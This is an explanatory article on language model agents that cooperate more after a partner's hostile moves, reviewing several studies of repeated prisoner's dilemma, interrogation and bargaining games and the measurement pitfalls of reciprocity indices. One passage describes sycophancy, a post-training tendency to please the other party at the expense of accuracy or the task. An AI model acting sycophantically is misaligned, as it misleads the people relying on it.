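# Language model agents that respond backwards to their partners

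## What it means to respond backwards

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to act for a person or organisation (its principal), for example by buying things, settling a dispute or bargaining over a price. Researchers study how these agents treat a partner by having the two play simple games over many rounds. The partner may be a person, another model or a fixed program. Most models cooperate more with a partner that has just cooperated, but a few have done the reverse and cooperated more after the partner harmed them. Researchers mostly call this "anti-reciprocal" behaviour. It is also called inverted contingency, which means that an agent cooperates or concedes more after its partner's hostile moves than after cooperative ones. The direct evidence is thin and comes from a few models in games with two possible moves, so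 conclusions about the behaviour depend a good deal on what counts as an instance.

In the purest form of the pattern, an agent plays ten rounds against each of two partners. In every round, both sides choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The first partner always defects, but the agent cooperates in all ten rounds and finishes with 0 points to the partner's 50. The second partner always cooperates. The agent cooperates in the first round, defects in the remaining nine, and finishes with 48 points to the partner's 3. In real models the pattern is much weaker, a difference of some percentage points one way or the other.

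### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The game in this example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two bank robbers sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get only token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating, and confessing counts as defecting.

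The payoffs can be any numbers that keep this order: the temptation to defect alone (5 in the example) is highest, followed by the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1), and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0). Defecting then always earns more within a single round, 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

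When the game is repeated, a player also has to consider how a move now can affect what the partner does next. The best-known rule for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won the first of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Tit-for-tat would score 9 points against the defector above and 30 against the cooperator. It loses the first round to the defector and defects in every later round, while it cooperates with the cooperator throughout.

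Researchers put the game to a language model by describing it in a prompt. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models this way in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Each prompt stated the payoffs in words and listed the moves from all earlier rounds. The model then chose between two moves, which were labelled with arbitrary letters, such as J and F, so that the labels would not hint at the friendly option.

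Affonso also gives the standard way to score the result. Count how often a model cooperated in the round after its partner cooperated, and how often in the round after its partner defected. The reciprocity index is the first rate minus the second:

*reciprocity index = P(cooperate | partner cooperated) − P(cooperate | partner defected)*

Tit-for-tat scores 100 percentage points, and a rule that always does the opposite of the partner's last move scores minus 100. Rules that ignore the partner, such as always cooperating or always defecting, score zero, so the index does not measure how cooperative a model is overall. In Affonso's data, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected, for an index of 88.3 points. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in either case (2.1% and 1.0%), but its index of about 1 point is not inverted.

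Forgiveness, or cooperating after a partner defects, does not count as inversion either. GPT-4o Mini cooperated after 18.3% of its partner's defections, but it cooperated after 67.2% of the partner's cooperative moves, so its index was still well above zero, at 48.9. Only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had an index below zero, and even that result may depend on the set-up. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) used the same four payoffs with a different prompt and found that the same model played something close to tit-for-tat with occasional forgiveness.

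The index measures only how a model responds to its partner's last move. A model may also tend to repeat its own last move whatever the partner did. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency persistence. If the index is calculated carelessly, persistence can look like a response to the partner, or the reverse.

There is another way to read the index, as the return a partner gets on its own cooperation. LaPorte and Nowak (2023), in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, work with a simple form of the dilemma in which cooperating costs a player *c* points and gives the other player 1 point. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability *p* after cooperation and *q* after defection, and write *r* for *p* − *q*, which is the reciprocity index as a fraction. A partner that cooperates in a share *x* of the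 rounds will, over a long game, receive *q* + *rx* points a round and pay out *cx*. Its average payoff is therefore

*q* + (*r* − *c*)*x*

and cooperating is worth its while only if *r* is greater than *c*. Say *c* is 0.25. Against an agent with an index of 0.88, the partner gains 0.63 points by each cooperative move. Against an agent with an index of −0.2 it loses 0.45, since it pays the cost of cooperating and also makes the agent less likely to cooperate next time. So a partner that only wants points, and has worked out that it is facing an inverted agent of this kind, should defect in every round.

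### Against the partner, or against one's own interest

An agent with a negative index may still be behaving rationally. The index compares the agent's moves with the partner's and doesn't take payoffs into account. An agent can respond against its partner's behaviour and still serve its own interest well.

In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Swerving is the cooperative move. A driver who keeps going while the other swerves wins. If neither swerves, they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. The same four payoffs can represent this game with the bottom two swapped, so swerving alone earns 1 and crashing (mutual defection) earns 0.

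| Agent's payoff | Partner cooperates (swerves) | Partner defects (goes straight) |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, agent defects | 5 | 1 |
| Chicken, agent swerves | 3 | 1 |
| Chicken, agent goes straight | 5 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent scores more by defecting whatever its partner does, but in Chicken its best move depends on the partner's. If the partner is going to keep going, the agent should swerve and get 1 point; if the partner is going to swerve, the agent should keep going and get 5. If the partner usually repeats its last move, the agent's best policy is therefore to swerve after the partner keeps going and to keep going after the partner swerves. This policy produces a strongly negative reciprocity index, even though the agent is playing correctly.

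Sensible players don't always have a negative index in Chicken. Besides the two stable outcomes in which one side yields and the other doesn't, the game has an equilibrium in which both players randomise. With these payoffs, each swerves one time in three regardless of history, so the index is zero. Still, the example shows that we can't call a negative index a mistake without knowing the payoffs.

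In the prisoner's dilemma, responding backwards earns more than responding in kind when the partner always cooperates, but less when the partner always defects. Exploiting the cooperator by defecting earns 5 points a round, compared with 3 for cooperating, while cooperating with the defector earns 0, compared with 1 for defecting. An agent trying only to maximize its score would therefore defect against both. It would have got 50 and 10 points in the two ten-round games described at the start, where the inverted agent got 48 and 0.

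Cooperating after a partner defects usually loses points, but it can be worthwhile if the partner responds by cooperating. When the agent and a tit-for-tat partner are stuck defecting against each other, a single cooperative move loses the agent 1 point, and the partner copies it in the next round. If the agent then keeps cooperating, both return to 3 points a round. This fails if the partner keeps defecting, or if the agent defects again as soon as the partner starts cooperating.

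### Anti-tit-for-tat

Affonso writes that the anti-reciprocal pattern corresponds to no equilibrium strategy or known heuristic in game theory. The claim about heuristics is too strong, since the study's own list of scripted opponents includes "reverse tit-for-tat", which does the opposite of what the other player last did. Axelrod, a Python library of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, contains two versions of it: "Bully", which opens by defecting, and "Anti Tit For Tat", also known as "Psycho", which opens by cooperating. The opening move can have a lasting effect. If the two play each other, Bully defects and Psycho cooperates in every round, because each does the opposite of the other's last move. Bully scores 5 points a round and Psycho scores 0.

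Anti Tit For Tat and ordinary tit-for-tat repeat a four-round cycle when they play each other. Both cooperate, then Anti Tit For Tat defects alone, then both defect, then Anti Tit For Tat cooperates alone. It scores 3, 5, 1 and 0 points in those rounds, an average of 2.25, and its partner averages the same. Each would have averaged 3 if both had always cooperated. LaPorte and Nowak call every rule with a negative *r* a "negative reactive" strategy, with reverse tit-for-tat as the extreme case, and they note that it does poorly in evolutionary simulations, where rules that score well spread through a population and the others die out.

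Responding backwards is useful in one case, when a player needs to recover from its own mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, each then copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting indefinitely. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, searched all 65,536 deterministic rules that look back two rounds for ones that recover from such accidents, resist repeated exploitation and take advantage of unconditional cooperators. Four nearly identical rules passed. A player following the one they chose plays tit-for-tat until it notices a mistake of its own, then does the opposite of its partner's moves until cooperation returns.

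If both players follow this rule, the repair takes three rounds. In the first, the player at fault defects again because its partner has just cooperated, while the partner, still playing tit-for-tat, retaliates for the original defection. In the second, the player at fault answers defection with cooperation, but its partner retaliates again. In the third, both cooperate. As a safeguard, the player at fault returns to tit-for-tat if its partner defects twice in a row while it is cooperating. A short run of inverted moves can therefore be part of a sound strategy, provided the agent itself was to blame and stops when the repair fails. This does not justify responding backwards to everyone all the time.

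### Backwards bargaining

In most negotiations, the sides exchange offers that concede a little or a lot, rather than choosing between two moves. The natural counterpart of the reciprocity index is then the slope relating an agent's concession to its partner's last one. A seller responds backwards if it drops the price by £10 after the buyer concedes nothing, but by only £2 after the buyer comes up by £10. If larger concessions from the partner generally lead to smaller ones from the agent, the slope is negative, just as the index is in the matrix game.

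People do this too. Researchers who study human negotiation call it "matching" when negotiators answer concessions with concessions, and "mismatching" when one side makes a bigger concession and the other responds with a smaller one. In *To Match or Not to Match?*, Griessmair and Druckman (2017) give the usual rationale for mismatching, which is that a conciliatory negotiator looks soft, so the other side can demand more with little risk that the talks collapse. The same logic applies to defecting against a partner that always cooperates.

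The other half, giving way to a partner that won't move, is closer to the game of Chicken. A poor deal is the best one available if a failed negotiation leaves both sides with nothing and the partner will walk away. But the same concession gives money away if the principal has a decent alternative or the partner is bluffing. Readers can't tell which case applies from a transcript of the offers alone.

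Concessions are also harder to count than moves in a matrix game. In Griessmair and Druckman's experiment, 107 students sold tablet computers online to a counterpart whose offers followed a script. After several small concessions on single issues, the counterpart made one large offer. It moved two steps towards the student on price and one step on online storage, but took back one step on licence length. Price was worth up to 400 points to the student, storage 240 and the licence 120, each over nine levels. If the steps are equal in value, the package was worth 115 points more to the student than the previous offer. A student who didn't weigh the issues could easily have seen it as a mix of gains and losses.

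The students' responses depended on how they interpreted the offer. They were more likely to match it when the talks had been cooperative, and also when the counterpart explained the offer's purpose. A negative slope can therefore come from a misread offer as well as from a settled habit of punishing generosity. Anyone measuring a language model's concessions has the same problem, and has to score every offer against both sides' payoffs before comparing the offers.

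### Base models, post-training and sycophancy

Language models acquire their habits in training, whereas a programmer wrote Bully's rule on purpose. The first stage of training produces a base model, which has learned to predict text from an enormous quantity of it. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves as an assistant, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. One known side effect is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the other party at the expense of accuracy or the task. Affonso could not tell from the game data whether the anti-reciprocal pattern came from contrarian reasoning learned in training or was an artefact of training on human ratings.

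## Where inversion has been observed

Inverted contingency has been observed in four models, and the effect is modest in all of them. The clearest example is Llama 3.3 70B, the only one of Affonso's 25 models with a negative reciprocity index. It cooperated in 14.3% of the rounds after its partner cooperated and in 22.2% of the rounds after its partner defected. Han and colleagues found two more inverted models among the six they tested, and a fourth, from a study of small models, qualifies on a narrower measure.

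Many other models that seem backwards at first are forgiving or flat. A flat model has an index near zero, usually because it nearly always defects or nearly always cooperates, whatever its partner does.

### One model in 25

Affonso's models came from seven developers and played 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and guessing games. The reciprocity index uses the ten that Affonso groups as cooperation games. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs. Three are public goods games, in which four players each decide how many of ten tokens to put into a common pot that pays out to everyone. In the remaining three, players share a resource that collapses if they take too much, split a restaurant bill equally whatever each orders, or decide whether to visit a bar that is worth going to only when it isn't crowded.

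Sixteen of the models, including Llama 3.3 70B, played against each other, copies of themselves and scripted programs, five times for each combination of game and partner. These were mostly the cheaper models. The other nine were stronger models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they played only against the scripts, once for each combination. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 scripts, including always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game.

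Llama 3.3 70B played 346 cooperation games of ten rounds each. The first round has no previous move to respond to, which leaves nine rounds per game, or 3,114 in all. Of these, 1,157 followed cooperation and 1,957 followed defection. The table compares its results with those of some other models.

| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection | Index (points) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
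| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | +88.3 | responds in kind |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | +83.3 | responds in kind |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | +60.0 | responds in kind |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | +27.9 | forgiving |
| Ministral 14B | 48.3% | 24.1% | +24.2 | forgiving |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | +7.7 | nearly flat |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% | +6.4 | nearly flat |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | +1.1 | flat |
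| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 | inverted |

The other 16 models all had an index of at least 29 points. So apart from Llama 3.3 70B, the only models near zero were three that hardly cooperated with anyone.

An index of −7.9 points is small. Llama 3.3 70B made about 600 cooperative moves in the rounds used for the index, which would have been zero if 57 of those moves had come after cooperation instead of after defection. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. If every round were an independent draw, the margin of error would be about 2.7 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because rounds in the same game depend on each other, and Affonso does not give one for the index. The index also pools ten different games and every kind of partner, which creates other problems.

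### Two halves of the pattern

Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that cooperated fairly often after its partner defected but rarely after its partner cooperated. Neither rate is unusual by itself. Ministral 14B and DeepSeek R1 cooperated slightly more often than Llama after a defection, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and the two small GPT-5 models cooperated less often than Llama after cooperation. But the other models that cooperated fairly often with defectors cooperated at least twice as often with cooperators, and those that rarely cooperated with cooperators did so even less with defectors.

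An explanation has to cover how the model responds to both cooperation and defection. Giving in to hostile partners would explain why the model cooperated after a defection, but not why it defected in 86% of the rounds after its partner had cooperated. Taking advantage of soft partners would explain those defections, but a player that only wanted points in each round would also defect against defectors.

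Llama 3.3 70B's low rate of cooperation after its partner cooperated may have less to do with the partner than it seems. The model cooperated in only 19.9% of all rounds. Judging by its rates in later rounds, it opened with cooperation in only about a quarter of its games, before its partner had done anything, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 opened with cooperation every time. Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation rate also varied little between games, with a standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points, compared with 33.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. It cooperated in about two of every ten rounds against almost any partner, and slightly more often with partners that defected, which is much closer to flat behaviour than to pure inversion.

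Despite its low cooperation in the cooperation games, Llama 3.3 70B was about as trusting as Anthropic's models in Affonso's trust games. In these games, one player sends tokens that triple in value on the way, and the other player chooses whether to return any. On an index of trusting behaviour that runs from 0 to 1, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.59, while Anthropic's models averaged 0.57 and OpenAI's averaged 0.40.

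Affonso also counted words in the reasoning that the models wrote alongside their choices. Llama 3.3 70B used "cooperate" 2.3 times per thousand words and "optimal" 2.4 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 used them 8.2 and 1.2 times, respectively. This might suggest that Llama 3.3 70B approached the games more as calculations than as relationships. But the counts combine all rounds, so they don't show what Llama wrote after a defection.

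### The same model with a different prompt

Pal and colleagues described a single previous round to Llama 3.3 70B and asked for its next move, instead of letting it play a whole game. They did this 50 times for each of the four possible previous rounds.

| Previous round | Llama 3.3 70B cooperated | Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Model cooperated, partner defected | 13 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
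| Model defected, partner cooperated | 49 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Both defected | 28 of 50 | 21 of 50 |

If the four situations count equally, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 99% of the time after its partner cooperated and 41% of the time after its partner defected, which gives it an index of 58 points. This behaviour is forgiving and far from inversion. The model also cooperated in all 50 trials of the opening round.

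The two studies differed in several ways. Affonso announced ten rounds, showed the full history, shuffled the labels of the moves and let the model write out its reasoning. Pal and colleagues said there would be "several rounds", always used L for cooperation and R for defection, and asked for a single letter with no explanation. They also chose settings that make a model's answers more predictable and tested only the prisoner's dilemma. Any of these differences could matter, since even one extra sentence in the prompt changed how the model played. When told that the game would end after each round with a given probability, Llama 3.3 70B switched to grim trigger and stopped forgiving defections.

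None of the other four models that Pal and colleagues tested was inverted overall, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was inverted after its own defections. It then cooperated in 21 of 50 trials if the partner had also defected and in 1 of 50 if the partner had cooperated. After its own cooperation, it responded in kind. This is close to a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats a move that scored well and changes one that scored badly. A player following this rule defects again after defecting against a cooperator, which earns 5 points, but tries cooperating after mutual defection, which earns 1. Part of a model's behaviour can therefore look inverted when the model is only reacting to its own score.

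Pal and colleagues also had the five models play each other for ten rounds. When the models knew only that the game would last at least ten rounds, they all cooperated throughout. When they knew it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round. These games cannot reveal an inverted model, because the only defections came when no rounds were left in which to respond.

### Two more cases in an interrogation game

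Han and colleagues told each model that it was a suspect in a criminal interrogation and had to minimize its penalties: 0 for defecting alone, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating alone. Every model played ten-round games against a copy of itself. The researchers wrote the prompt in five languages and multiplied the penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. They also told each copy that it was either cooperative or selfish, but not what they had told the other copy. With ten repetitions of each combination, every model played 2,000 games.

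Han and colleagues measured how a model responded to its partner separately for rounds after the model's own cooperation and rounds after its own defection, then averaged the two results. This keeps the model's tendency to repeat its own last move from being counted as a response to its partner. The table uses their published figures to split the average back into its two parts. All numbers are in percentage points, and a negative number means the model cooperated more after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated.

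| Model | Average partner effect | After the model's own cooperation | After the model's own defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +24.3 | +41.5 | +7.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | +18.9 | +19.6 | +18.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +16.9 | +18.9 | +14.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +14.1 | +19.4 | +8.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | −9.5 | −18.0 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −17.1 | −0.3 | −33.9 |

The 95% intervals for the two negative averages are well below zero, at −10.7 to −8.3 for Qwen3 235B and −18.5 to −15.8 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The paper's main text mentions only Qwen3 235B as negative. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite appears in the appendix because Google had marked that version as provisional and other researchers might not be able to run it again. Han and colleagues state that they based this choice on the version's name, not its results. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite included, two of the six models were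 inverted.

Qwen3 235B was inverted only after its own cooperation, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only after its own defections. Qwen3 235B was 18 percentage points less likely to cooperate again if its partner had cooperated too than if its partner had taken advantage of it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was 34 points more likely to switch to cooperation after mutual defection than after exploiting its partner. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern in the study by Pal and colleagues, so Flash-Lite's inversion might come from a tendency to change moves that bring low payoffs. That would not explain Qwen3 235B's behavior, since it tended to stop cooperating when cooperation had brought a high payoff and to continue when it had brought the lowest.

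Both inverted models also tended strongly to repeat their own last move. That move shifted the cooperation rate by 75 points for Qwen3 235B and 62 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, far more than the partner's last move did. In 60% of its games, Qwen3 235B made the same move in all ten rounds, so its partner's moves can only have made a visible difference in the other 40%.

For some models, the size of the penalties affected play more than the partner did, even though it should make no difference as long as the penalties stay in proportion. Grok 4.20 cooperated 27% of the time with the smallest penalties and 91% of the time when the penalties were twice the baseline. A partner effect of ten or twenty percentage points in one set-up is therefore weak evidence about what a model will do in another.

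### Selfish instructions that increase cooperation

The instructions about being cooperative or selfish sometimes had the opposite of their intended effect. With the two smallest sets of penalties, where no number in the prompt was greater than 1, all five models in the main text cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. The gap ranged from 13.5 percentage points in GPT-5.4 Nano to 91.1 in Qwen3 235B. With larger penalties, the instructions had the intended effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, by a little over 20 points each, and almost no effect on GPT-5.4 Nano. Grok 4.20 and Qwen3 235B still cooperated more when called selfish, by 30.3 and 67.9 points.

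Han and colleagues think the story in the prompt is the most likely reason Grok 4.20 and Qwen3 235B reversed the instruction throughout. A "cooperative" suspect could be one who stands by a partner in crime or one who helps the police. A model that interpreted the word the second way would defect when told to be cooperative. This ambiguity doesn't explain why two other models reversed the instruction only when the numbers were small, and the researchers leave that question open.

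Confusion about the word "cooperative" can't explain an inverted response to the partner, though. A model that mistakes defection for the friendly move and reciprocates will defect after its partner defects and cooperate after its partner cooperates, so its index will still be positive.

The results also show that the two reversals are separate, so a model that acts against its instructions does not necessarily reward hostility. Grok 4.20 reversed the instruction at every scale but responded to its partner in kind. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the most inverted towards its partner, but it followed the instruction at every scale, with a gap of more than 55 points in the right direction. Only Qwen3 235B showed both reversals.

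### Small models against generous and extortionate partners

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B. The models played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against four programs from an earlier experiment with people. Two programs were generous. They always cooperated after the model cooperated, and sometimes after it defected. The other two were extortionate. They defected in the first round, then cooperated only after the model had cooperated, and not always then. The stricter one cooperated 69% of the time after mutual cooperation and 54% of the time after it had defected while the model cooperated.

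Jung and colleagues measured how much more a model cooperated with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, and how much more it cooperated after mutual cooperation than after its partner had exploited it.

| Model | Generous minus extortionate (points) | After mutual cooperation minus after exploitation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +53 | +93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | +33 | +47 |
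| Gemma 3 12B | +7 | +14 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | +2 | +9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −12 | −28 |

A low score on the first measure is not always a failure to stand up to exploitation, though Jung and colleagues read it that way and call it "passive compliance" when the model keeps cooperating. Against the stricter extortionate program, a player that always cooperates earns about 1.9 points a round over a long game, while one that always defects earns 1. Always cooperating is also better than always defecting against the generous programs. A player that had worked this out would cooperate with everyone and score about zero on the first measure. Olmo 3 7B and Gemma 3 12B look flat on this measure, which may or may not be a mistake.

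Llama 3.1 8B cooperated less with generous partners than with extortionate ones, and it was 28 points more likely to cooperate after its partner exploited it than after both had cooperated. Qwen3 235B behaved similarly after rounds in which it had cooperated. The measure leaves out rounds after the model's own defections, so it is not a full reciprocity index, and Llama 3.1 8B counts as inverted only in this narrower sense. A reminder in the prompt that the best move in one round may not give the best total score changed its result only slightly, to −18 points. The same reminder made Qwen3 8B, which was already responding in kind, much better at telling generous partners from extortionate ones.

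In another experiment in the same study, two models cooperated less when their group included more cooperative partners. Jung and colleagues put five copies of a model in a group, where every copy played ten rounds with every other copy. In some groups, two of the five had instructions to keep cooperating and to forgive occasional defections. The copies without these instructions cooperated about 12 points less in such groups if they were Llama 3.1 8B, and about 9 points less if they were Gemma 3 12B, which could be a sign that they were taking advantage of the cooperative copies. Among the copies without these instructions, cooperation rose by 14 points for Qwen3 8B and 12 points for the DeepSeek model.

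These models did favour well-behaved partners when Jung and colleagues paired them with strangers for a single round and showed them each stranger's record. Across Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, cooperation was 37 points higher with strangers who had a good reputation than with those who had a bad one. A written score may be easier to act on than a list of moves, but the researchers did not test that.

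### Fixed and changing partners

A behavior loosely related to inversion is cooperating more in situations where there is less reason to. People usually cooperate more when they keep the same partner, because they can build trust and punish defection. In a 100-round experiment with people, players cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when their partners kept changing. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with five small open models.

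In the fixed condition, two copies of a model played each other and could see their past moves. In the changing condition, the researchers told one copy that its opponent would change from round to round, and paired it with a copy that had no memory. Microsoft's Phi Mini MoE cooperated 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing partners. Llama 3.1 8B also cooperated more with changing partners. Gemma 7B cooperated less with changing partners, as humans do, but the drop was only from 93% to 88%. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions.

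This is weak evidence of inversion. Each result seems to come from one run of 100 rounds, and Gao and Raffo ran no statistical tests. The comparison also concerns what a model was told about its partners, not how it responded to their moves. Phi Mini MoE could have responded in kind within each condition and still cooperated more in the second, for instance because its partners there cooperated more. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated about equally in both conditions. In the fixed condition it played a copy of itself that always cooperated, so the result doesn't show how it would have treated a defector.

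Insensitivity to payoffs is also distinct from inversion, since a model can disregard the stakes of a game and still respond to its partner in the ordinary way. In experiments by Pal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the same rule whether the game had a 1% or a 50% chance of ending after each round. It also kept to that rule as the researchers raised the cost of cooperating, until cooperation no longer brought any joint benefit. Under this rule, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation and always defected after its partner exploited it.

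### How rare it is

Affonso, Han and colleagues, Pal and colleagues, and Jung and colleagues tested 39 different models between them. Four, or about one in ten, had a negative score on at least one measure of how they respond to a partner's moves: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.1 8B. That share probably overstates how common full inversion is, since Llama 3.3 70B was positive in its other test and the score for Llama 3.1 8B covers only some of its rounds. But most of the 39 models faced only one prompt design, and a model that responded in kind under that design might not under another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an index of 63.4 points in Affonso's games but a partner effect of only 24.3 points in the interrogation game. The two calculations differ, but a drop of that size would turn a weakly positive score negative.

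The newer models in these studies mostly responded in kind. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had indices of 60 points or more in Affonso's tests, although each index is based on only one game per combination of script and game type. The four studies do not cover later generations, whose behavior is hard to predict from past versions. Across OpenAI's smaller models, overall cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over a few versions. The response to a partner can change just as abruptly. In the interrogation game, the partner effect was −17.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and +16.9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a later model in the same line.

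## The view that the inversion is a measurement artefact

A model can get a negative reciprocity index without reacting to its partner. The index compares rounds that follow cooperation with rounds that follow defection, and the two sets may come from different games, partners or stages of a game. If a model happens to cooperate more in the conditions where partners defect more, it will look inverted. This is a serious possibility for Llama 3.3 70B, the clearest example so far. It is a weaker explanation for Qwen3 235B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the two inverted models in the interrogation game.

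### Adding up different games

Suppose a model plays 100 rounds of each of two games and ignores its partner in both. In the first game, it cooperates in 10% of rounds and its partners cooperate in 80%. In the second, it cooperates in 30% and its partners cooperate in 20%.

| | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection | Index (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0 |
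| Second game | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 0 |
| Both together | 14 of 100 (14%) | 26 of 100 (26%) | −12 |

The index is zero in each game but −12 in the combined data. Most of the rounds after cooperation come from the game in which the model rarely cooperates, and most of the rounds after defection come from the other one. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. For two equally long games, write *a*₁ and *a*₂ for the partners' cooperation rates, *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the model's, and *a* for the average of the partners' two rates. A model that ignores its partner then has a combined index of

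(*a*₁ − *a*₂)(*m*₁ − *m*₂) / 4*a*(1 − *a*)

which is negative whenever the model cooperates more in the game where its partners cooperate less.

Affonso calculated the index from this kind of combined data, pooling all the cooperation games and all the opponents. Llama's figure comes from all 3,114 rounds of its 346 cooperation games.

Moreover, responding backwards is sensible in at least two of the ten games. One is the El Farol bar game, in which a player benefits from going to the bar only if fewer than 60% of the players go. With two players, each wants to do the opposite of the other, as in Chicken. An agent that plays well against a partner that tends to repeat its choices will therefore have a negative index, whichever choice counts as cooperation.

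The other is the commons game, where each player takes up to 50 units from a shared stock and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 70. With two players, the best reply is to take 20 if the partner takes 50, and 50 if the partner takes 20.

El Farol may not be in the index. Affonso lists it as a 20-round game, but all 7,668 cooperation games in the published counts, across all 25 models, lasted ten rounds. Either El Farol was shorter than described or the analysis excludes it.

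Llama could have an index of −7.9 points without responding to its partner if the games differed enough. Its partners cooperated in 37% of the relevant rounds overall. If the games fell into two equal groups, with partners cooperating 57% of the time in one and 17% in the other, Llama would have to cooperate about 10% of the time in the first group and 28% in the second. Differences of that size between a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game would not be surprising. The mix of games was also uneven. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was part of the same design, has 616 cooperation games to Llama's 346, so pooling may have affected the two models differently.

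### Partners that react to the model

The second problem can arise within a single game. Many of Llama's partners chose their moves partly in response to its earlier ones. The 16 cheaper models faced much the same set of partners, yet those partners cooperated in 62% of the relevant rounds against Gemini 3 Flash and in only 37% against Llama.

Tit-for-tat is the simplest example. Its last move copies the model's move from two rounds ago, so a model that tends to repeat itself will also tend to match tit-for-tat's last move. The model appears to reciprocate when it is only repeating itself. Against reverse tit-for-tat, the same model appears inverted.

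The size of this effect depends on the model's persistence, *s*, which is the rate at which it cooperates after its own cooperation minus the rate after its own defection. If nothing else affects its choices, this difference in cooperation rates is multiplied by *s* with each further round, so it is *s*² after two rounds. The model's index over a long game is therefore *s*² against tit-for-tat and −*s*² against reverse tit-for-tat. With a persistence of 0.75, about the figure for Qwen3 235B in the interrogation game, the index would be 56 or −56 points, even though the model ignores its partner in both cases.

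Among Affonso's 13 scripted opponents, tit-for-tat, its generous and suspicious variants and a script called "mirror" mostly or always copied the model's last move, while reverse tit-for-tat and "anti-mirror" did the opposite. The copiers outnumbered the scripts that did the opposite, and most of the other language models in the study also responded in kind, so ordinary persistence would have tended to push Llama's index up. Persistence could make the index negative only with an unusual mix of partners, in which those that did the opposite made up a large share of Llama's games.

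### Separating persistence from reciprocity

Researchers can remove the simplest form of this problem by also taking the model's own last move into account. Write CC, CD, DC and DD for the model's cooperation rates after the four possible previous rounds, with its own move first. CD, for example, is how often it cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected. Han and colleagues summarise the four rates with an overall level and three differences:

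- *persistence* = ½(CC + CD − DC − DD)
- *reciprocity* = ½(CC + DC − CD − DD)
- *matching* = ½(CC + DD − CD − DC)

Persistence is the effect of the model's own last move on whether it cooperates, and reciprocity is the effect of the partner's last move. Matching is how much more the model cooperates when the two players made the same last move than when they made different ones. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on the other two measures. Win-stay, lose-shift scores 1 on matching and 0 on the other two.

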